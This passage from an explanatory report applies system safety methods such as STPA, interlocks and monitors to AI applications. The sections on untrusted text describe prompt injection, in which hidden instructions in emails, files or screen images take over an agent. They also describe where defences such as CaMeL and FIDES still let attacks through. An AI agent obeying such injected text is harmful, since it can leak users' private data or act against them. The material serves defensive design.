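Each entry needs a context, since an adult dose is dangerous only when the patient is not an adult. The context should describe the real situation rather than the controller's information about it. "The assistant drafts an adult dose because the record gives the wrong age" already includes a cause, which would keep analysts from looking for others. Analysts also list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it exists. The pharmacist might stop the adult dose, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which the pharmacist misses it. This suits the ordered strategy because designers then can't use a safeguard from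 a later stage as a reason not to look for one from an earlier stage.

In the fourth step, the analysts write scenarios of how the losses could happen. In some, a controller might give an unsafe instruction because of faulty logic or because information is wrong, late or missing. In others, the instruction is correct but something goes wrong afterwards, as when a nurse gives a correctly ordered drug to the patient in the next bed. Leveson and Thomas insist on whole scenarios because a list of separate factors doesn't show how they combine. In the child's case, an error in the units, a screen that hides the weight and a pharmacy check that relies on the same weight together let the overdose through. The analysts use the scenario to write new requirements, such as showing the doctor the weight, its unit and the patient's age on one screen.

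### Ranking by severity before likelihood

The team can rank its hazards by severity almost at once, because each hazard leads to a loss on the list, and the people affected can decide that a death is worse than a disclosed record. The harm an overdose could do depends mainly on the drug and the patient, and pharmacists know a good deal about both before anyone designs the assistant.

Likelihood is harder to estimate because it depends on the design, which does not exist yet. Leveson and Thomas argue that in systems that rely heavily on software, nobody can know it even after the detailed design is finished. Engineers can measure how often a type of valve breaks, but a software error takes effect whenever certain conditions occur, so its frequency depends on how often they do. The hospital could measure the model's error rate on old records but would still not know how often staff will enter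 bad data, or how often a tired doctor will sign a draft that looks complete.

Records of past accidents are of limited help in identifying hazards. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, writes that most systems now differ significantly from their predecessors, and that people may come to use even an unchanged design differently. The hospital may have years of reports about orders that doctors wrote themselves, but checking a draft written by somebody else is a different task.

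Estimates of rare events can also be badly wrong. The handbook describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers on real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even when there are reasonable ways they could arise.

A presentation at the STAMP Workshop (2021), a meeting about STPA and the accident model behind it, proposed changing the risk matrix, a table engineers commonly use to score each hazard by its severity and likelihood. It suggested replacing likelihood with a judgement of how effective the measures against the hazard are. A team can make that judgement earlier, but it does not give the number of losses a year, which a company needs to divide a budget between hazards. The standard procedure that the National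 Academies describe still includes an estimate of likelihood for setting priorities. The hospital will need one too, and a trial in which pharmacists check every draft could provide the first useful figures. The hospital can look for ways to eliminate the most severe hazards before it has those figures.

### Studies of STPA on AI applications

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. The support for this sweeping claim is weak, because they are STPA's leading proponents and refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. The research on AI applications consists mostly of worked examples.

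Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems. The first was a statistical model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes and delivers it without human approval. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The lead author carried out all three analyses, using one meeting with the developers and a published paper for the sepsis model, and eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers for the insulin program.

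The four steps worked for all three systems, though some needed adapting. The researchers added losses that aviation engineers rarely consider, such as loss of creativity. They also found scenarios that standard STPA does not usually cover, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what a model can do and its safeguards no longer fit. For the sepsis model, one hazard was a doctor misdiagnosing a baby. Rismani and colleagues observe that an audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a false alert or misunderstood a correct one.

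The study shows that people can use STPA to find plausible hazards in AI systems. The researchers checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, but they did not try a competing method on the same systems or check whether the predicted harms occurred. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' views, and suggest having several different analysts compare their lists. Hazards identified with STPA can still be poorly worded. One hazard in the study is that the system "creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements", which is close to "the model gives a wrong answer". In another study, mentioned by Bloomfield and Rushby, Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

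STPA takes time and expertise that many software teams lack, so researchers have tried handing parts of it to language models. STPA's fixed phrases, such as "not provided" and "stopped too soon", are easy to turn into questions. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes an early experiment of this kind on a water heater, in which two analysts judged the model's answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to help engineers with STPA's third and fourth steps.

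*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts at analysing hazards in a car's emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. It concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to work without human intervention, but that it might outperform the experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Prompts written specifically for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant but less comprehensive. That trade-off is awkward for hazard analysis, because a reviewer can delete an irrelevant hazard but may never notice a missing one. Newer models may do better on both counts.

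In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then asked for designs at each of four steps that match Leveson's, and the model helped them find 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard.

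Even after merging, the list is at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than dangerous states. Hong and colleagues say that without a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated one entry, that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Yet the three hazards they developed further were poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They may have chosen these for illustration, since theirs is a position paper with a single example, but a team that followed the same path could leave the danger to hikers until last. A language model can easily lengthen the list, but people still have to rank it by severity.

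The tool can also cause harm if engineers rely on an incomplete analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to this class of tools and treats the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call as controllers.

### When the uses are open-ended

Bloomfield and Rushby think that designers can anticipate the hazards of an AI system with a specific function by considering that function and its surroundings. They recommend imagining a careless or malicious person in the same job. Microsoft could have foreseen the trouble with Tay this way. Tay was a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day hostile users taught it to post racist messages. For a general-purpose model, designers would have to consider every function people might give it and every place they might use it, which is impossible.

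Rismani and colleagues met this difficulty with the image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to determine whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they limited the analysis to making and sharing one product, a storyboard. An artist chooses the prompt, filters screen the images and somebody decides whether to publish. This made the analysis workable, but it leaves out anyone who uses the same generator to forge a photograph. Some researchers apply STPA directly to general-purpose models, with much broader hazards. One hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards do not match a model's actual capabilities.

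Giving a system a specific function does not make every cause of a hazard predictable. The National Academies' committee notes that systems in open surroundings will meet new things, such as unfamiliar vehicles or diseases, even within their operating domain, the conditions they were designed for. The hospital will meet new drugs and unusual patients. Its hazard list can stay complete more easily than a list of causes could, because a wrong dose is still a wrong dose even if the drug did not exist during the analysis. But a change of function would make the hazard list incomplete. If doctors start asking the assistant to write instructions for patients going home, a patient could follow bad advice about diet or driving without ever receiving a wrong dose. The hospital would have to return to its list of losses before allowing the new use.

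## Eliminating hazards from the design

Once designers have written down the hazards, they can look, for each one, for a design in which it cannot arise. Leveson lists five tactics for this, which engineers first used on plants and machines. Each has a rough counterpart in applications with an AI component.

| Tactic | Physical example | Counterpart in an AI application |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Cleaning with water and detergent instead of a flammable solvent | A conventional component in place of the learned one |
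| Simplification | A pipe that withstands the pump's highest pressure, and so needs no pressure alarm or relief valve | A model that does not learn in use |
| Decoupling | A bridge that takes a road over a railway, in place of a level crossing | Separation of untrusted input from powerful actions |
| Removing opportunities for human error | Plugs shaped so that nobody can join the wrong wires | No authority over the dangerous actuator |
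| Reducing hazardous materials or conditions | Keeping fewer chemicals on site | A narrower operating domain |

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, arrived at a similar list after the chemical plant disaster in Flixborough, England. He called his 1978 paper on the disaster's lessons "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". His methods are to keep less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form (cold or diluted, for example) and simplify the plant. Engineers call the result inherently safer design.

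Like ISO's "inherently safe design", the term also covers changes that only reduce a hazard. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) requires only that the remaining consequences be tolerable. For example, factories used to make nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. In today's small continuous reactors it spends two minutes, so for the same output the reactor holds about a sixtieth as much explosive at any moment. The rest can still explode, and Leveson classifies this change as controlling a hazard, not eliminating one.

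### The tactics in AI applications

A hospital laboratory could train a model to read the handwritten labels on blood samples, or it could print a barcode on each tube. A barcode contains a check digit, which lets the scanner reject almost every misread code. Barcodes therefore nearly eliminate misreading, but they address only one cause of the hazard "a result goes to the wrong patient", because a nurse can still stick a label on the wrong tube. Replacing a learned component also requires a conventional one that can do the job. Developers usually use a learned component because they could not write the rules by hand, as with recognising pedestrians. They may still be able to split the task and give the learned component only the part where its errors do little harm.

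Freezing a model's parameters before release prevents users from teaching it new behaviour, as they did with Tay, and ensures that they use the version that testers examined. But the model then cannot adapt to new conditions until somebody retrains and retests it. Some applications store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model, so their behaviour can change even when the parameters don't. Designers who want to prevent this have to limit or clear the stored notes as well.

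Designers can eliminate a hazard by denying a component the authority to cause it. Suppose a sawmill uses a vision model to grade boards. If the model can send a board to one pile or another but has no connection to the saw, no grading error can start the blade. But the model can regain that authority indirectly. If the mill later installs a saw that starts whenever a board arrives from the sorter, the model can start the saw, although nobody decided that it should. Designers therefore have to trace what a component's outputs trigger elsewhere in the system.

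A narrower operating domain can remove situations that a model handles badly, such as the highway crossings in the Tesla crash, or reduce the energy in any collision. A 30-kilogram delivery robot at 6 kilometres an hour has about 42 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145,000 joules, nearly 3,500 times as much. Even with the car's vision model and the same error rate, the robot would be far less likely to kill anyone, though it could still trip a pedestrian or block a wheelchair. Developers of general-purpose models try something similar when they filter dangerous material out of the training data.

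### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Decoupling has received the most detailed work in AI because software agents both read text from strangers and act for their users, which is a dangerous combination. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it can mistake text in the email for the user's request. An attacker may therefore take control of the agent by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

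Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions or use another model to detect them, but both methods only make a successful attack less likely. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language model. They propose restricting what agents can do, so that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. The table shows their six ways of doing this.

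| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can no longer do | Tasks the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reach the model through the data it fetches | Anything that is not on the list or requires the model to read the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads any outside data | Add an action | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds |
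| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Tasks that do not split up by document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Reach the model that has the tools | Tasks in which outside text must determine the steps |
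| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the program | The same tasks as with the dual model |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Shape the reply, if the injection was in the prompt | Replies that depend on the user's exact words |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sorts files on a computer, which a user might ask to find all tax documents and move them to one folder. If the assistant can run any command, malicious instructions in any file it reads could take it over. If it can only choose from ready-made commands, it is immune to such instructions, but it can no longer recognise a tax document by reading it, which was the reason for using a language model. If it commits in advance to the commands for finding and moving files, injected instructions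 can still use those two commands to move private files to a public place. The best design sends a separate model to each file to ask whether it is a tax document, and accepts only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file then ends up in the wrong folder.

How much an agent loses depends on its job. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from fixing the plan in advance, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which steps it takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it cannot see its query's results, it cannot notice that they fail to answer the question and try another query.

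### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known version of the fifth pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read today's calendar, format the entries, and email the result to John Doe.
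2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step involves making sense of outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the tool and the data and allows or refuses the call.

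Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a second email or change this one's recipient, because the privileged model wrote both into the program before anything read the calendar. They can still change the text of the schedule, and the policies address this remaining danger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares the policies with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing confidential data, whereas a CaMeL policy can block that email because of where the data came from.

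The first three steps eliminate a hazard, while the fourth is an active control because it has to check every call and decide correctly. Somebody also has to write its policies. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these policies are tied to single calls, so they are poorly suited to rules about sequences, such as "make a backup before deleting anything".

CaMeL's developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), they report that it completed 77% of the tasks securely, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found a much larger loss. With the policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far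 fewer tasks. With them switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category of attack succeeded, so much of CaMeL's protection evidently depends on the policies and not just on separating the two models.

In two of the reruns without policies, the attack succeeded despite the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, which gave control to whoever had written the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently developed systems have trouble with the same kind of task, such as making a payment as a document directs. Because the user has asked the agent to obey the document, a record of where the data came from cannot distinguish a genuine instruction from a planted one.

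### Which tasks an agent loses

Microsoft's FIDES system provides the clearest figures on lost tasks. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. If the planning model reads untrusted data, FIDES bars the model from certain actions for the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted data in variables that the model can pass from tool to tool without seeing their contents.

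Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions completes it whatever the data are. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data-independent, because the agent can follow the same steps for any emails. "If one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar" is data-dependent, because someone has to read the emails before deciding whether to act.

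The table compares how an ordinary agent and FIDES performed on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, along with the share of data-dependent tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules enforced | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
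| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

The ordinary agent without rules allowed 152 injections to succeed. A probabilistic defence, in which the model sets aside the tools it does not expect to need, reduced this to 20. With the rules enforced, no genuine injection succeeded against any of the designs. This protection lowered FIDES's task completion rate from 84% to 50%, averaged over the four settings.

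Part of that loss occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of variables and read untrusted data it did not need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well lose fewer tasks this way. The rest of the loss is intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. A better model cannot complete these tasks unless the designers relax the rule.

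Designers can relax it in a limited way. In the meeting example, a quarantined model could read the emails and return only yes or no. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but one bit of information is too little to carry instructions for anything else. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but did not include it in their tests. Designers can also have the system send blocked actions to the user for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents that track their data in this way ask for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent without tracking, and complete as many tasks. But the safety of each action sent to the user depends on the user's attention, so those actions fall outside the first stage.

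Separation is harder to achieve when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected system completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each. The higher figure applies only if there is a way to tell which of the five attempts succeeded.

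This design prevents an attacker from adding actions to the plan, but not from deceiving the model that looks at the screen. A misleading image on a web page can send the agent down the wrong branch of its own plan, for instance to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried two methods of cross-checking what the model sees, and attacks got past both. CaMeL's policies help little here, because the same click might delete data or log in, depending on what is under the cursor.

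All these figures come from fixed sets of tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that current benchmarks lack long tasks in changing environments, where an agent has to revise its plan, and may make defences look both safer and more useful than they are. A company that wants to know what it would lose should sort its own users' requests into data-independent and data-dependent ones. The mix of the two differs so much between AgentDojo's office and banking tasks that an average over both is a poor guide to either.

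### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea without a new architecture. It considers three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

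An email assistant with all three properties could read a spam message, follow its instructions to collect private emails, and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, so it cannot summarise a first enquiry from a new customer. Without B, it works in an environment with no private data, which makes it useless for managing a real inbox. Without C, it can read everything but cannot write to strangers unless a person checks the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session, for example by searching the web and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal files.

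Meta reports no benchmark results for the rule, so it is unknown how many tasks agents can no longer complete under it. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. One of its examples is a coding agent with B and C, which can change a company's live systems but reads only trusted material. Dropping A largely removes the hazard that an outsider controls the agent. But it removes only one cause of the hazard that the company's customer records are destroyed, because the agent might still misunderstand an honest request and delete them. A developer who follows the rule still has to check it against each hazard on the list.

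### Withdrawing a function from some users

Sometimes the only way to eliminate a hazard is to remove the function that creates it. Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to fictional characters played by a language model. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months. Other families brought similar cases. The company first added safeguards for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. These users could still make videos and stories with the characters.

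One hazard here is that a child in distress confides in a character whose replies make things worse. Better filters and links to a helpline would make this less likely, but without open-ended chat it cannot happen. Character.AI therefore did not have to predict which conversations would go wrong, which it had no reliable way to do.

But Character.AI removed open-ended chat only for users it believes to be under 18. To identify them, it uses a model that estimates a user's age and outside companies that check it. The change therefore eliminates the hazard only for children the company identifies, and a 15-year-old who passes for an adult can still chat freely. Ending open-ended chat for everyone would have eliminated the hazard for these children too, but it would also have ended the company's main product. Some teenagers may also have moved to other chatbots, where they would still face the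 hazard and Character.AI could not control it.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the cases of Garcia and several other families. That month, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI over its treatment of children. The families' cases concerned harm from before the withdrawal, so the settlements don't show whether it worked. The share of users under 18 who still reach the open-ended chat would be better evidence.

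### Are interpretable models inherently safe?

All the designs so far change what surrounds a model or what it can affect. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney looked for inherent safety in the model itself. He sought a machine learning counterpart to each of Möller and Hansson's four groups of safety principles. For safe fail, he proposed models that give no answer when their confidence is low. For inherently safe design, he proposed using models that people can interpret and excluding any input that does not cause the outcome.

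He argues that training data may contain patterns that do not hold where people will use the model, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A complex model can pick up such a pattern unnoticed. If people can interpret the model, they can find the pattern and remove it.

Rich Caruana and colleagues published the standard example in 2015. Their model, which predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Because the model was interpretable, the researchers could see the rule and correct it.

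The example also shows why interpretability alone does not eliminate a hazard. The interpretable model contained the same dangerous rule as an opaque one would have, and it became safer only because someone read the rule, understood what it meant for patients and corrected it. Within the ordered strategy, such checking counts as a valuable review procedure.

Later experiments give reason to doubt that people will reliably notice such errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made participants worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information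 to take in. The participants were members of the public judging single predictions, whereas Caruana's team were specialists examining a whole model, so the result is stronger evidence against showing a model's workings to its everyday users than against expert review before release.

Varshney's proposal works best for models small enough to check completely. If a model is a table with 40 rows, an engineer can read every row and confirm that none recommends more than the maximum dose, so no input can make the model exceed it. This check doesn't protect against incorrect inputs. The child whose weight a nurse had entered in the wrong units would still receive an overdose, because the excessive dose was below the adult limit. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones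 afterwards. Interpretable models make hazards easier to find, but designers still have to remove them.

### A test for elimination

Designers should claim to have eliminated a hazard only if it could not arise even if every safeguard failed. To test this, an assessor writes down the hazard and lists everything in the design that detects, checks, refuses, warns or asks for approval. The assessor then assumes that all of these fail at once and that the AI component produces the worst output it can. If the hazard can still arise, the designers have only made it less likely.

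The sawmill passes as long as nothing connects the model to the saw. The delivery robot passes for the hazard "the machine hits someone at 50 kilometres an hour" if its motor cannot drive it that fast, but fails if the motor is powerful enough and only software limits the speed. An email assistant that has no means of sending messages passes for the hazard "private emails reach a stranger". The version that reads only emails from trusted senders fails, because it relies on a filter to decide whom to trust, and an attacker may be writing from a friend's account. Character.AI's withdrawal fails because it depends on an age check.

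CaMeL's design can eliminate some hazards but not others. Even if all its policies failed, text in a calendar entry could not add an action to the program that emails the schedule, but it could change what the email says. If the privileged model writes a program that follows instructions in a file, the design eliminates neither hazard.

Few software hazards pass a strict version of the test, because one program usually enforces the limits on another. The agent with read-only access to customers' orders nearly passes, but it relies on the database to block every deletion. That protection could fail if the database has a bug or an administrator changes the setting. Designers who rely on read-only access should state this assumption, so that somebody checks the setting and keeps a backup. They could also give the agent a separate copy of the records and no connection to the originals. The agent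 then couldn't destroy the originals, but its answers would be only as recent as the last copy.

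## Making hazards less likely through engineered controls and human supervision

Designers can rarely eliminate a software hazard in the strict sense, so they usually have to move to the second stage and add controls. A control might be a steel fence, a program that blocks dangerous commands, or a person watching a screen. Each prevents the hazard only under certain conditions, which designers need to know before they rely on it.

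### Passive and active controls

Where feasible, Leveson prefers passive controls, such as the deck of a mower, to active ones, which have to detect a condition and respond to it. Passive controls rely on physical principles and tend to fail into a safe state. On old railways, for example, a cable held the signal arm in the "clear" position, and if the cable broke, the arm moved to "stop" without a sensor having to detect the break. Similarly, air pressure holds a vehicle's air brakes off, so a burst line applies them.

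An active control needs a sensor, a person or program that decides what to do, and a device that does it. All three must work in time. If each works 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole control works only about 97 times in 100. Many active controls stand idle for months, so a fault can go unnoticed until the control is needed. *Procedural, Active, and Passive Safety*, a chapter on the chemical industry, describes four emergency power units that failed to start, three of them in hospitals.

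Engineers can test an idle sensor by regularly simulating the condition it should detect. Where a missed detection would be dangerous, Leveson suggests doing this and adding another device to check that the sensor responds. But she warns that each addition makes the protection more complex, and so less likely to work when people need it.

Passive controls restrict the design more than active ones, and sometimes none fits. A fence around a factory robot keeps people away from it, but also prevents the robot from handing parts to a worker. A light curtain, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam of light, lets the robot and worker work together but depends on electronics. Software offers few passive controls, since a rule in a program protects people only while the program runs correctly. But if an AI component moves a mechanical arm, a steel stop can limit how far the arm swings,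 whatever command the component sends.

### Lockouts, lockins and interlocks

Leveson's slides cover five kinds of control that engineers use in the second stage. The table adds an AI example for each and the main assumption behind it.

| Control | What it does | Physical example | Example in an AI application | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout | Makes a dangerous state hard or impossible to enter | A fence around high-voltage equipment | An agent's account that cannot approve payments | There is no other way in |
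| Lockin | Keeps the system in a safe state | A governor that limits an engine's speed | A cap on how many emails an agent can send in an hour | The limit is right for the situation |
| Interlock | Enforces an order of events, or blocks an action under certain conditions | A car that starts only in "park" | An agent that can delete files only after a backup | The information about the condition is true |
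| Monitor | Looks for signs of trouble and triggers a response | A gas detector | A program that checks each dose a model drafts | The signs appear early enough, and the monitor does not share the fault |
| Redundancy | Provides more than one part for the same job | Two relief valves | Two models that must agree | The parts do not fail for the same reason |

Leveson considers adding legs that extend sideways to keep the robot for the Space Shuttle's heat tiles from tipping. An interlock must then prevent the arm from extending unless the legs are out. The legs create a new hazard, because they could damage equipment if the robot drove off with them extended, so a second interlock must keep the base still until the legs are retracted.

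Both interlocks depend on the position of the legs. The controller needs a sensor on the legs to detect it, because a leg might jam after the command to extend is sent. Leveson would have the software treat the position as "unknown" after a restart until it receives a sensor reading, since somebody may have moved the legs in the meantime.

An explosion in a US Air Force system shows the danger of skipping this feedback. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and lights on the control panel indicated that it had opened, but it was still shut. The engineers had wired the lights to show only that a signal had reached the valve. The operator therefore saw no reason to open the second valve, and the pressure kept rising. An AI agent can make the same mistake if it assumes a backup is finished because it has issued the command.

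Some interlocks wait for a person's permission, and designers have to make sure that nothing else can supply it. According to Leveson, designers of nuclear weapons cannot protect all the wiring against every fire, accident or act of sabotage, so they require an arming signal too complex for such an event to produce by chance. An agent that makes a payment once the word "yes" appears in a conversation has no such protection, because the model or an incoming email could supply the word. A one-time code that the user enters on a separate device would be much harder to produce by accident.

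Technicians have to override interlocks to test or repair a machine, and may forget to restore them. Leveson recommends designs that make it hard to leave an interlock disabled and stop the dangerous function if the interlock fails.

### The Therac-25

Designers sometimes replace a hardware interlock with software meant to do the same job. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine that used electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it after two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the computers in the older machines only added convenience to hardware that could work without them. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored how the machine spread its electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software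 for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but left out programming errors, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. The analysis apparently covered only hardware faults.

Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The first was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, its engineers said it could not.

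After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection regulator asked for additional hardware interlocks. Four more patients then received overdoses. AECL found a software problem only in April 1986, after the second of two accidents in Tyler, Texas. Several of the program's tasks ran at the same time and shared data without proper coordination, so the result could depend on which finished first. Such errors, called race conditions, are hard to find because they appear only with particular timing.

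According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner report that the related problems in the Therac-20 injured nobody, and that nobody recognised them until after the Therac-25 accidents. The interlocks had protected patients but also hidden the fault. AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, and the older machine's good record was no evidence that those routines were safe without the interlocks.

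AECL recalled the machine in 1987 for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors. The problems went beyond the hardware. One person had written the software over several years with very little documentation, and AECL twice told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Leveson and Turner also note that coding errors like these rarely cause computer-related accidents. Most such accidents come from flawed requirements, as at the English chemical reactor. A separate interlock can protect against both kinds of error if its own requirement is correct.

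Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where companies still use hardware backups, software often controls them. An assessor who finds a "hardware interlock" on a drawing should therefore check what controls it.

### Monitors and redundant parts

A monitor checks whether a machine is working properly or whether a measurement has passed a limit. It should be independent of what it monitors, but Leveson explains that this is difficult because most monitors need information from the system they check, and reading that information may corrupt it. The designers of the monitor may also have made the same wrong assumption as the designers of the system. For example, if both assumed that a patient's weight is always recorded in kilograms, the monitor would miss an overdose caused by a weight entered in pounds.

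A monitor can also create a hazard. In June 1980, US military headquarters received warnings of a major nuclear attack. The warning network regularly sent test messages, each reporting zero missiles, to show that its circuits worked. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers checked the warning sensors directly, found that they had detected nothing, and cancelled the alert. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers then removed the missile counts from the test messages.

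Redundancy protects well against failures from wear, because two pumps rarely break on the same day. It protects much less against design errors, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its backup navigation computer ran the same software as the main one, and both shut down because of the same error.

Engineers have had separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. Leveson reports that such programs shared many faults, and that neither data nor theory supports claims that this method is extremely reliable. The same doubt applies to two AI models trained on much the same data. Redundancy also adds cost and complexity, and can give people false confidence.

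### How often two safeguards fail together

The example of the two cut-offs showed that multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives too low a figure when they share a cause of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby also call such multiplication simplistic. A formula that allows for shared causes gives the probability that both fail as:

p1 × [b + (1 − b) × p2]

- p1 is the probability that the first safeguard fails when people need it.
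- b is the share of those failures whose cause also disables the second safeguard. It lies between 0 and 1.
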